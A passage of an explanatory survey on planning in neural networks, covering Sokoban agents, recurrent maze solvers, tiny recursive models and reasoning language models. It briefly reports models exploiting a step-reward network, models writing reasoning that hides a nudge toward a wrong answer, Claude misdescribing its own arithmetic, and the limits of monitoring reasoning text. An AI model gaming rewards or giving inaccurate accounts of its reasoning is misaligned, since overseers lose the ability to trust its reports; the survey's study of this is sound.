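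Larger puzzles need other methods. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains an AlphaZero-style search on versions of a level with fewer boxes before moving to the whole level. Each action in the search is a push instead of a single step, which makes the sequences shorter.

More recent work has used Sokoban and its search methods for other purposes. The 2026 comparison of the Looped Actor with a memoryless DRC does not show whether a trained policy can now match tree search on hard levels. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to the reasoning steps of language models, limiting the number of model queries instead of the number of positions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gives language-model agents a world model to consult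 before they move, in Sokoban among other tasks. The agents fail to make good use of it. Thinker, by comparison, had 50 million frames of practice with its model.

High solve rates may also be weaker evidence of planning than Sokoban's reputation suggests. Hamrick and colleagues concluded from MuZero's success with shallow search that popular test environments, possibly including Sokoban, may not fully test sophisticated reasoning.

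### Predicting an agent's next moves

An explicit search leaves a record of the moves it considered, which could help people anticipate what an agent will do and stop it in time. Chung, Niekum and Krueger tested this on Sokoban in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), using MuZero, Thinker, a DRC(3,3), and a memoryless network trained with IMPALA, a standard model-free method. Each agent trained for 25 million steps. A separate network then learned to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

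Given only the board and the current action, the predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40% of the time. When it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero's search had visited most, its accuracy rose to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's imagined sequences helped about as much. For the DRC and the IMPALA network, access to the hidden activations improved accuracy only moderately.

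The activations might have helped because they contained a plan, or because they described the board in a more convenient form. The experiment could not separate these explanations. Chung and colleagues classified the IMPALA network as non-planning, but Taufeeque and colleagues found readable box plans in a similar ResNet. The DRC had also trained for only 25 million steps, a stage when Bush and colleagues found plans still developing.

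The test also suits MuZero's plans better than the DRC's. MuZero's search produces an ordered list of actions. The DRC stores directions on squares, which show where a box will go but not when the agent will push it. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the DRC's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than their baseline. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues accurately predicted box moves much further ahead. How predictable a DRC is therefore depends on whether one is predicting its next few actions or the routes of the boxes.

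An agent without an explicit plan can still be predictable, given a good separate world model. Chung and colleagues trained such a model alongside the DRC and the IMPALA network, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. When the model was accurate, this worked better than using MuZero's or Thinker's plans.

They then made the model worse by shrinking it, making a quarter of the agent's actions randomly fail, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. Accuracy at predicting actions generally fell less for the explicit plans than for the simulated play. A search can still choose the same action when its imagined boards are wrong, if its values are good enough. But an agent playing inside a poor model sees boards unlike any from its training and may act differently than it would in the real game.

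The advantage was not consistent in another test, which involved predicting whether the agent would step on a randomly marked square within five moves. With poor models, sometimes the predictions from explicit plans stayed more accurate and sometimes those from simulations did. In one example, the shrunken model omitted the marked square and let the agent push a box through a wall.

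## Maze networks run for longer than in training

Extra thinking steps help the DRC solve a few more Sokoban levels. Some maze-solving networks gain much more from extra time, and still work when run for hundreds of times as many rounds of computation as in training. These networks learn by supervision from mazes with the correct route marked, and they are not agents, since they never make a move or receive a reward. They can show what a recurrent network can compute, but not whether an agent would learn to compute it from reward.

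### From 9×9 mazes to 801×801

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. These sizes count walls as well as floor, so a 9×9 maze is a 5×5 grid of rooms. The network passes a picture of the maze repeatedly through a block of four convolutional layers, with the same weights each time. A few final layers then classify each pixel as on or off the shortest path, and the answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

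Networks trained with 20 iterations of the block solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 iterations and more than 70% in 25. But running longer could spoil a correct answer. In one maze, the output was right at the seventh iteration and wrong again by the ninth. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this problem *overthinking* and made two changes to prevent it. One was to feed the maze back in at every iteration, which they call *recall*. In the earlier networks the maze entered only once, so the activations had to preserve its layout while also holding the partial solution, and errors could build up. With recall, each iteration computes

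φ_k = r(φ_{k−1}, x),

where φ_k stands for the activations after k iterations, r is the repeated block and x is the maze.

Bansal and colleagues also changed the training. A network that always trains on its output after exactly 30 iterations may learn steps that are only useful at a particular point, such as the fifth iteration. They let the network run for a random number of iterations, n, and then trained it to reach the solution in k more, with n + k at most 30. Only the last k iterations affected the weights. The network thus learned to improve whatever partial solution it had, including a faulty one. For mazes, this *progressive loss* was weighted at 0.01 and the ordinary loss after 30 iterations at 0.99.

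The table shows the highest accuracy that each type of network reached at any number of iterations. All of them trained on 9×9 mazes.

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent with progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent with recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent with both | 99.9% | 97.3% |

The figures are averages over several training runs. They exclude about one in five of the networks with recall because those networks had not fully learned the training mazes. Networks could solve the 59×59 mazes only with recall, and progressive loss helped them succeed more reliably. The best networks needed nearly 1,000 iterations to reach 97.3%.

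Networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201 in 2,000 iterations, and 20 of the 26 failures had just one wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 iterations, about 670 times as many as in training. (A caption in the paper gives 10,000, but the stated number of layers matches 20,000.) On chess puzzles, where harder problems are no larger than easy ones, using both changes raised the best accuracy on harder puzzles only from 78.8% to 82.7%.

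Recall also lets a network recover when something changes halfway through. Bansal and colleagues ran networks on a 13×13 maze for 50 iterations, then replaced the activations with those from a different maze. Networks with both changes always solved the maze in their input, after about 29 more iterations on average, while networks without recall never did. When the researchers moved the goal two steps closer to the start, networks with recall corrected their answer within a few iterations. A network on the two-door grid would need the same ability if a door closed during its computation.

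Recall does not prevent overthinking in every network. The DRC receives the encoded board at every tick, but its solve rate falls slightly after long waits.

### Filling in dead ends

The mazes in these experiments have no loops, so exactly one route connects any two squares, and any route found is the shortest. A simple way to find it is to keep deleting dead ends until only the route is left. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a network, based on Bansal and colleagues' design, that seems to do this. After training on 9×9 mazes, it ran for 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze, and the post shows its output at each iteration. *Understanding Mesa Optimization Using Toy Models* describes the rule as discarding, at each iteration, every square with only one remaining neighbor, except the start and the goal.

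The small maze below shows how the rule works.

```
     1  2  3  4  5
a    S  .  .  .  .
b    #  #  .  #  .
c    .  .  .  #  #
d    .  #  .  #  #
e    .  #  .  .  G
```

At first, the only dead ends are b5 and e1, because the rule does not delete S or G. Deleting b5 turns a5 into a dead end, and deleting a5 does the same to a4. The left branch is one square longer, so it takes one more round to delete. In the next diagram, each number is the round in which the rule deletes that square, and the stars mark the squares that remain.

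```
     1  2  3  4  5
a    S  *  *  3  2
b    #  #  *  #  1
c    3  4  *  #  #
d    2  #  *  #  #
e    1  #  *  *  G
```

The rule finishes in four rounds, the length of the longer branch. The spreading rule from the two-door grid would need eight, because S is eight moves from G. The process is less tidy in the trained network, where negative values spread from the dead ends and positive ones from the start and goal. A junction stays unresolved until all but one of its branches have a value.

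Suppose the wall at e2 opens. The left branch becomes a detour that leaves the route at c3 and rejoins it at e3, taking six moves instead of two. Every square on the detour has at least two neighbors, so the rule deletes none of them, and its answer includes both the detour and the direct route. The spreading rule would still find the shortest route because it counts steps.

### Loops and new starting points

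In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested DT-Net, one of Bansal and colleagues' trained networks, on mazes that differed from its training mazes in more than size. They also tested PI-Net, another group's network, which searches for activations that further iterations would not change. Both networks had been trained only on 9×9 mazes without loops, in which the start was always a dead end.

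When run for 3,000 iterations on larger mazes of the same kind, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but did worse above 59×59.

The researchers then allowed the start to have more than one open neighbor. On 9×9 mazes, this lowered DT-Net's accuracy from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Extra iterations did not help. The mistakes were often in the starting square or next to it.

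To add loops, they removed each remaining wall between neighboring rooms with probability p, which they call *percolation*. Both networks' accuracy dropped quickly as p rose above zero. DT-Net's output stopped changing after 30 iterations, so running it longer could not correct its errors.

These two failures have different implications for whether the network learned an algorithm. Dead-end filling fails on loops, so a network that had learned it should fail there too. Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, and the outputs matched 98.8% of the time, including many wrong answers. This is good evidence that DT-Net learned a general procedure, though not one for finding shortest paths. Its training mazes had no loops, and both methods give the same answer on such mazes, so training did not favor a shortest-path method.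 Knutson and colleagues suggest this is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

The failures with open starts count against the claim. If S were at a2 in the small maze, a1 would be another dead end, and the rule would delete it in the first round. DT-Net fails on 28% of 9×9 mazes with a freely chosen start, so it learned only an approximation of dead-end filling that depends on a detail of how the training mazes were made.

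Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different values of p, and this more varied training helped with loops. Even p = 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy, although only about 15% of the mazes would then contain a loop (a loopless one has 16 walls between rooms, and 1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 0.15). But as p rose, the networks became worse at generalizing to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their behavior to any known algorithm.

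The tests also cast doubt on Bansal and colleagues' explanation that their networks can run for so long because the activations settle into a fixed state. In 98 of 100 mazes measuring 59×59, DT-Net eventually alternated between two states, yet its answers stayed correct. PI-Net always settled but made more mistakes on large mazes. In other designs, the activations do settle when the network solves the maze. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes a recurrent network that outputs the next move instead of a whole route. On a 61×61 maze, the network found the correct move only after the activations around the player had stopped changing.

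### Recurrent puzzle solvers since 2025

More recent work has focused on harder puzzles instead of larger ones. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, which has two transformer modules. The low-level module updates several times for each update of the high-level module, which produces the answer. HRM runs these updates in groups called segments, with up to 16 segments per puzzle.

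HRM includes versions of both of Bansal and colleagues' remedies. Its low-level module receives the puzzle at every update. Training runs in segments, each starting from the state the previous one left, and compares the answer with the solution after every segment. HRM also learns when to stop, from a reward of 1 for stopping at a correct answer. But it learns to solve the puzzles from supplied solutions, so its results do not show that reward can teach this kind of computation.

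*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with one two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM updates a working state six times and then its answer once, and repeats this cycle three times per segment. Over 16 segments, a puzzle passes through 672 layers in sequence, though the network has only about 5 million parameters. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) simplified the design further. Its model, STRM, keeps a single state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and takes its answer from the slow ones.

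Two benchmarks allow a comparison. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, all 30×30 with shortest paths longer than 110 steps. Each network was trained separately on each benchmark. Neither benchmark tests whether a network can handle larger puzzles than it trained on.

| Network | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
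|---|---|---|
| Transformer of HRM's size, one pass | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM, original results | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| TRM, retrained by Glass and colleagues | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| STRM | 92.1% | 94.2% |

The last two rows give each network's best results during training, averaged over two runs. TRM's improvement on Maze-Hard probably comes mainly from corrected training data. These mazes can have several equally short routes, but only one counts as correct. The original training program rotated and flipped each maze together with its marked route, which broke the rule for choosing between ties. Glass and colleagues recomputed the routes with the original rule. *Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using mazes with a single solution. TRM and STRM can handle loops, unlike DT-Net, but they had also seen loops in training.

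Running for longer than in training helps on Sudoku. STRM trained with up to 16 segments per puzzle. At the end of training, it solved 85.1% of test puzzles with 8 segments, 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64. Going from 16 segments to 64 cut errors by more than 60%.

Later segments seem to do much less on mazes. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that when HRM solves a maze, it nearly always does so in the first few segments. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, likewise found that the first step's output already contains much of the solution. This may be because attention can carry information across the whole maze in one layer, while a small convolution moves it only a short distance. Wang and colleagues, however, judged from pictures of HRM's intermediate answers that it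 explores several routes at once and then drops the blocked or inefficient ones.

A one-pass transformer nevertheless solved no mazes, so repeated segments may matter more for learning to solve mazes than for solving them afterwards. Tests on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, also support this. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM's two-level structure added little compared with a transformer of similar size, while repeated refinement over segments added a lot, especially during training. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of the results, training over several segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two-level recursion within each segment raised it only from 35.7% to 39%.

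*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) made a similar comparison on Sudoku. Networks that repeatedly refined their answer made steadily fewer errors over 16 steps, while a one-pass transformer got more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong. A recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than the hierarchical reasoning model (HRM). Recurrence therefore helps a great deal on Sudoku, but HRM's division into two levels does not seem to.

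They also looked for a plan inside HRM. Replacing its low-level state from the fourth step onward with one from another maze lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, so the answer depends on information in this state. Linear probes could tell with about 90% accuracy whether a route was valid, among other things, but removing the directions the probes had found did no more damage than removing random ones. By contrast, the directions Bush and colleagues found in the DRC could be used to redirect the agent.

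Recurrence alone does not make a network good at solving mazes. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a recurrent network that represents information by how its neurons' activity synchronizes over time. The network learned to solve mazes with little tuning, while LSTMs, which are also recurrent, struggled even after a lot of tuning.

Extra time also cannot help a network that has settled on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu found that HRM sometimes gets stuck like this, more often on Sudoku than on mazes. One remedy is to start several attempts with random variations. A version of TRM included in a survey by Glass and colleagues runs many such attempts in parallel, and the part of the network trained to recognize correct answers picks one. This version solves 98.75% of Sudoku-Extreme. Its recurrent computation takes place inside the network, but a hand-written procedure generates and compares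 the alternatives, much as in explicit search.

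## Language models that write out their search

Language models can compute for longer by writing more. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network runs through its layers once and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often for thousands of tokens.

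On the two-door grid with the left door closed, such a model might write: "Left, then down: wall. Go back. Right, right, down, down, left, left: goal." It has proposed a route, rejected it after checking it, and found another before making a move. In a tree search, a hand-written program keeps track of the routes and chooses which to extend. Here the program only appends the network's tokens to the text, and the network's output determines what the model tries next and when it stops.

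### Rewarding only the answer

A model can learn to do this without any examples of search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned from reward alone, starting from a network trained to predict text. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. A program checked the final answers, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases, and ignored the reasoning. (A second reward, for putting the reasoning between the right tags, makes no difference when all the responses earn it.) The training method then compared each response's reward r_i with the others:

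A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one gets A = 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. The same A applies to the whole response, including any failed attempts. A response that contains a mistake but recovers from it therefore gets the same A as one that was right from the start.

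If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from it. Guez and colleagues suspected the same problem in the Sokoban agents they trained on few levels. In DeepSeek-AI's early experiments, two smaller models did not improve, and their longer responses became repetitive.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. The word alone isn't proof of checking, but accuracy and length also jumped together when the researchers doubled the maximum response length late in training.

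R1-Zero might have picked up these habits from other reasoning models' output on the web. To test this, the researchers gave the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning models. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. The model didn't need to copy other reasoning models to improve, though it may have learned from the many corrected mistakes in human-written text.

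### Tokens and thinking steps

Writing tokens resembles the DRC's thinking steps in several ways. Both apply the same weights repeatedly while the problem stays the same, and both kinds of network can learn from outcome rewards to use that time. Both also tend to take longer when they need to. The DRC paces when its plan is poor, and R1, a more readable successor to R1-Zero, writes more on harder problems. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, a model without this training, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

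The DRC and a language model differ mainly in what one step passes to the next. The DRC passes on its full memory, a large set of numbers that it can overwrite. A language model can read activations from earlier tokens, but each layer receives only what the layers below it computed for those tokens. A result that first appears in the top layers can reach the bottom ones only as a written token. The text therefore serves as working memory, and failed attempts stay in it.

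The DRC can also extend several paths at once, while a language model writes one attempt after another. Random sampling of tokens lets the language model take a different route each time it tries a problem, whereas a DRC that starts in the same state always computes the same thing while it waits.

### Practice with mistakes

Reward is not the only way to teach written search. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained small language models on records of searches, including the mistakes. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 can make 18:

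74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, 30 − 12 = 18.

In one of the paper's sample traces, the search finds the first two steps of this solution early. It then explores four other first steps before returning to 30 and 12 and subtracting them. If a model were trained only on solutions, its training data would include the three correct steps but not the rest of the search.

Gandhi and colleagues trained one model on correct solutions to 500,000 problems and another on search traces for the same problems, generated with 12 versions of two standard search methods. Only 57% of the traces reached a correct solution, so the second model saw fewer correct solutions than the first, but it learned what to do after a wrong step. It solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions.

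Some of the second model's advantage may come from having more tries, because the comparison did not give the two models equal computation. The first model writes one short attempt, while the second can try many combinations, and a problem counts as solved if a correct path appears anywhere in its trace. The second model also did slightly worse than the average of the search programs it learned from, though those programs had exact arithmetic and the model made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

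Training the model further on its own successes, or with a reward for correct and short traces, raised its accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems whose original traces had failed, though another of the 12 programs might have solved the same problems. They also solved about 4% of problems that none of the 12 could solve, so they had gone somewhat beyond imitation.

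*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) repairs failed search traces so that the model can train on them. The method finds where a failed search missed the next step of a known solution, inserts that step and has the model continue from there. The resulting trace reaches the answer and is still much like the model's own search.

### Tree search outside and inside the text

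Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of external and written search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained MAV, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, on text describing positions in chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex. In one response, MAV can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each and name the best. It can also write out the position that follows a move. It learned to estimate values by imitating game engines (Stockfish in both kinds of chess), so, like the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues, it starts with the results of another program's search.

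For external search, a hand-written MCTS program calls MAV once for each new position. If MAV returns badly formatted text, the program never visits that position again. In three of the games, MAV also takes the place of a game engine, as MuZero's learned model does. In Hex, a game engine supplies the rules because MAV had not learned to track positions well enough.

The table shows Elo ratings without search and with 100 to 2,000 simulations per move. In each game, a simple MCTS with random playouts has a rating of 0, so ratings can't be compared between columns. MAV gives each move probabilities for 64 ranges of winning chances. The first two rows differ in whether the program scores the move by the most probable range or by the average.

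| Search | Chess | Fischer random | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, most probable range | 1,317 | 1,213 | 98 | 713 |
| None, average | 1,367 | 1,278 | – | – |
| 100 simulations | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |

More search helped in every game. In chess, each doubling from 100 simulations upward added about 63 points on average. Connect Four seems to have gained the most from the first 100 simulations. However, all the versions that searched also used the average for scoring, and that change alone added 50 points in chess, so some of the gain in Connect Four and Hex may come from better scoring.

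MAV's chess rating rose from 2,923 without search to 3,209 with 2,000 simulations, on a scale tied to published engine ratings. But a search of that size took about 12 minutes per move, while the Stockfish opponents had two seconds. Schultz and colleagues warn that this makes the ratings of the searching versions inaccurate, because the published ratings come from fast games.

To train MAV to write out its search, Schultz and colleagues fine-tuned it on search trees converted to text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how many moves ahead to look. The model then writes out the positions and their values, carries the values back to the starting position and gives a move, all in one response. They call this internal search, although the alternatives appear in the text and not only in the network's activations. In one example, the model's first choice is a move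 to d6, but after writing out the three most promising lines it switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

MAV also played better as its written search trees grew, up to four moves per position and two moves ahead. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of test positions. The written trees were much smaller than the largest external searches, so the results don't show which method uses computation better. The researchers also stopped the written-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the training trees did not favor the quickest wins and the model sometimes moved aimlessly when it was winning.

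This model also has less freedom than R1-Zero, whose written attempts have no set form. It follows a fixed procedure, and the prompt determines the procedure's size.

### Why DeepSeek set tree search aside

DeepSeek-AI also tried to train a reasoning model with tree search, following AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The model split its answers into marked steps, and MCTS used a value network to explore sequences of steps. The researchers then trained both the model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

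Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, so the researchers limited the number of continuations from each point, which could leave the search stuck among mediocre answers. The value network guides every step, so its errors affect the whole search. The researchers found it hard to train a network that could judge unfinished reasoning, so they could not reproduce the cycle of improvement that worked in Go.

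They had similar trouble with a network that rewarded individual reasoning steps. It was hard to define a step or check whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the network's mistakes. Checking only the final answer avoids these problems because it doesn't require judging intermediate steps. But it only works for problems whose answers a program can check, which is why R1-Zero trained mainly on subjects like mathematics and programming.

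The researchers report that tree search can improve a trained language model's answers if a good value network already exists. However, they could not use it to keep improving the model itself, which was search's most important role in MuZero.

### Voting over many attempts

A reasoning model can still benefit from an outside procedure that compares several of its responses. The simplest such procedure is majority voting, which collects many responses and picks the most common final answer. The table shows results from *DeepSeek-R1* on AIME 2024. The "distilled" models are smaller networks trained on R1's written reasoning.

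| Model | One response | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the right answer will usually win the vote. If it keeps making the same mistake, as GPT-4o may do on these problems, voting can't help. With 64 responses, the 7-billion-parameter model beat a single response from R1, which is about a hundred times larger.

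Voting raised R1's score by 7 percentage points, which is close to the most that any method of choosing among its answers could achieve. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, voting got 26 right, and R1 answered 27 correctly at least once in 64 tries. These models date from early 2025, and this test leaves stronger ones little room to improve.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more elaborate methods. In mathematics and programming, tree search commonly improves results by 10–40% over greedy decoding, which writes a single response by always taking the most probable token. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it uses much less computation than search, which typically runs 16 to 128 simulations in mathematics. A fairer test would give the same computation to voting or to one long response. The survey finds that search works best where a program can reliably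 check the final answer, a condition that also suited R1-Zero's training.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model may also plan within the computation for a single token, without writing anything down. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such planning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by having it complete rhyming couplets. They had expected it to write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

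In their main example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". The researchers used a second network to break the model's activations into *features*, each of which responds to a recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and activated the one for "green", the predicted last word changed, but the same edit at any other token had no effect. When they suppressed only "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. In a test on 25 other poems, 70% of the model's lines ended with the word the researchers had activated.

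These edits resemble the ones that sent Sokoban agents along another route. The model had a target word and adjusted the words before it to fit. It also had two candidate words active at once, which meets part of the definition of search, but the experiment did not show that it compared the lines each would lead to. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the planning.

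### Smaller models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model plans only if it represents a later word in a way that causes it to write that word, and this representation also shapes the words in between. A probe alone can't establish either condition. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its output far in advance, even though the model doesn't need to plan.

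Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were tested on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. Switching off the largest model's features for the later word made it less likely to write "an". Boosting these features fivefold in examples a model had failed made "an" more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

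This is planning one word ahead. When writing couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but even they rarely chose the other words in the line to fit the rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in three families of models, and that this signal was stronger in larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, these probes were more accurate than probes at the first word of the new line, by 0.11 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest. But when Ma and Rui swapped activations between prompts, they found that only the largest Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, used this information at the line break, although the other models also carried it. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, too, finding a solution inside the network was not enough to predict its output.

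An apparent replication of the Claude result in two small open models did not hold up. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that edits to rhyme features worked at a single position, as they had in Claude. A correction three months later stated that this position was the last token before the rhyming word, not the line break. An edit there can affect the next word directly, so the result is compatible with improvisation.

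*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up, tested four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. When the edit was at the line break and the model wrote the whole line, the inserted word was the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme did not change. Jacopin then replaced everything computed at the line break with activations from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This second test is better evidence that these models don't store a plan at the line break, because it does not depend on finding the right features. Jacopin does not regard the results as a refutation of the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a much larger model.

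### How far ahead models represent their text

Outside poetry, how far ahead a model plans seems to depend on the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes early work in which probes on GPT-2 could predict output four tokens ahead, but only from some layers. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on an artificial grammar represented little beyond the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths kept information about later steps. Choosing a good first step on a path can require knowing where it leads, so training on paths encourages more lookahead.

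*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) applied probes to models partway through their written reasoning. For the next two tokens, a probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time. Further ahead, accuracy stayed high only in tasks with a regular pattern. The models did not seem to start with an exact plan of their whole reasoning. This makes sense if they do much of the work in the text, since they can't predict which attempts will fail before trying them.

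### Reasoning that differs from the computation

A model's written reasoning is only part of its computation and may describe the rest incorrectly. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

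That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can mislead too. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the nudge. The models must have been considering that answer before they wrote the argument for it, so they did not arrive at it through that argument.

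Training can also shape the text for reasons unrelated to the computation. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

The text still matters. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, some intermediate results have to pass through written tokens. But a reader can't tell from the text alone which written steps affected the answer. Hanna and Ameisen note that anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning risks missing a plan that exists only in the activations.

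## Routes that training never showed

When the usual door on the two-door grid closes, whether an agent needs a search procedure to find the other one depends partly on what has changed. The table lists four kinds of novelty, with an example of each on the grid.

| What is new | Example | A tree search needs | A trained network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layout of a familiar kind | The doors are in different columns from the start | a map of the new layout | a general rule for finding routes |
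| A route that closes or opens mid-task | The left door shuts while the agent is walking | to search again with a corrected map | to replace a plan it has already formed |
| A route longer than any in training | The grid has 40 columns and one door at the far end | more time and memory | more rounds, and signals that survive the distance |
| Rules or goals | The goal moves, or the agent slides until it hits a wall | a new goal or a new model | to read the goal from its input; new rules usually take more training |

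Most scores on unseen levels, including the DRC's 99% on unfiltered Sokoban levels, measure only how well an agent handles new layouts of a familiar kind, because the same program generated the training and test levels. Other kinds of novelty require separate tests, two of which psychologists devised for rats.

### Detours and shortcuts

Edward Tolman argued that rats learn something like a map of a maze, while many psychologists of his time thought they learned only a chain of responses. In *"Insight" in Rats* (1930), Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats three paths to food. The shortest ran straight there. The middle one left the start in another direction and rejoined the short path partway along. The longest stayed separate until close to the food. When Tolman and Honzik blocked the short path near the start, the rats learned to take the middle one. Tolman and Honzik then moved the block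 to the stretch shared by the short and middle paths. Most rats reached the block, went back and took the longest path without trying the middle one.

Rats that had learned only an order of preference would have tried the middle path, which had always been the best alternative. To skip it, a rat had to combine where the block was with the fact that the middle path also went through that place.

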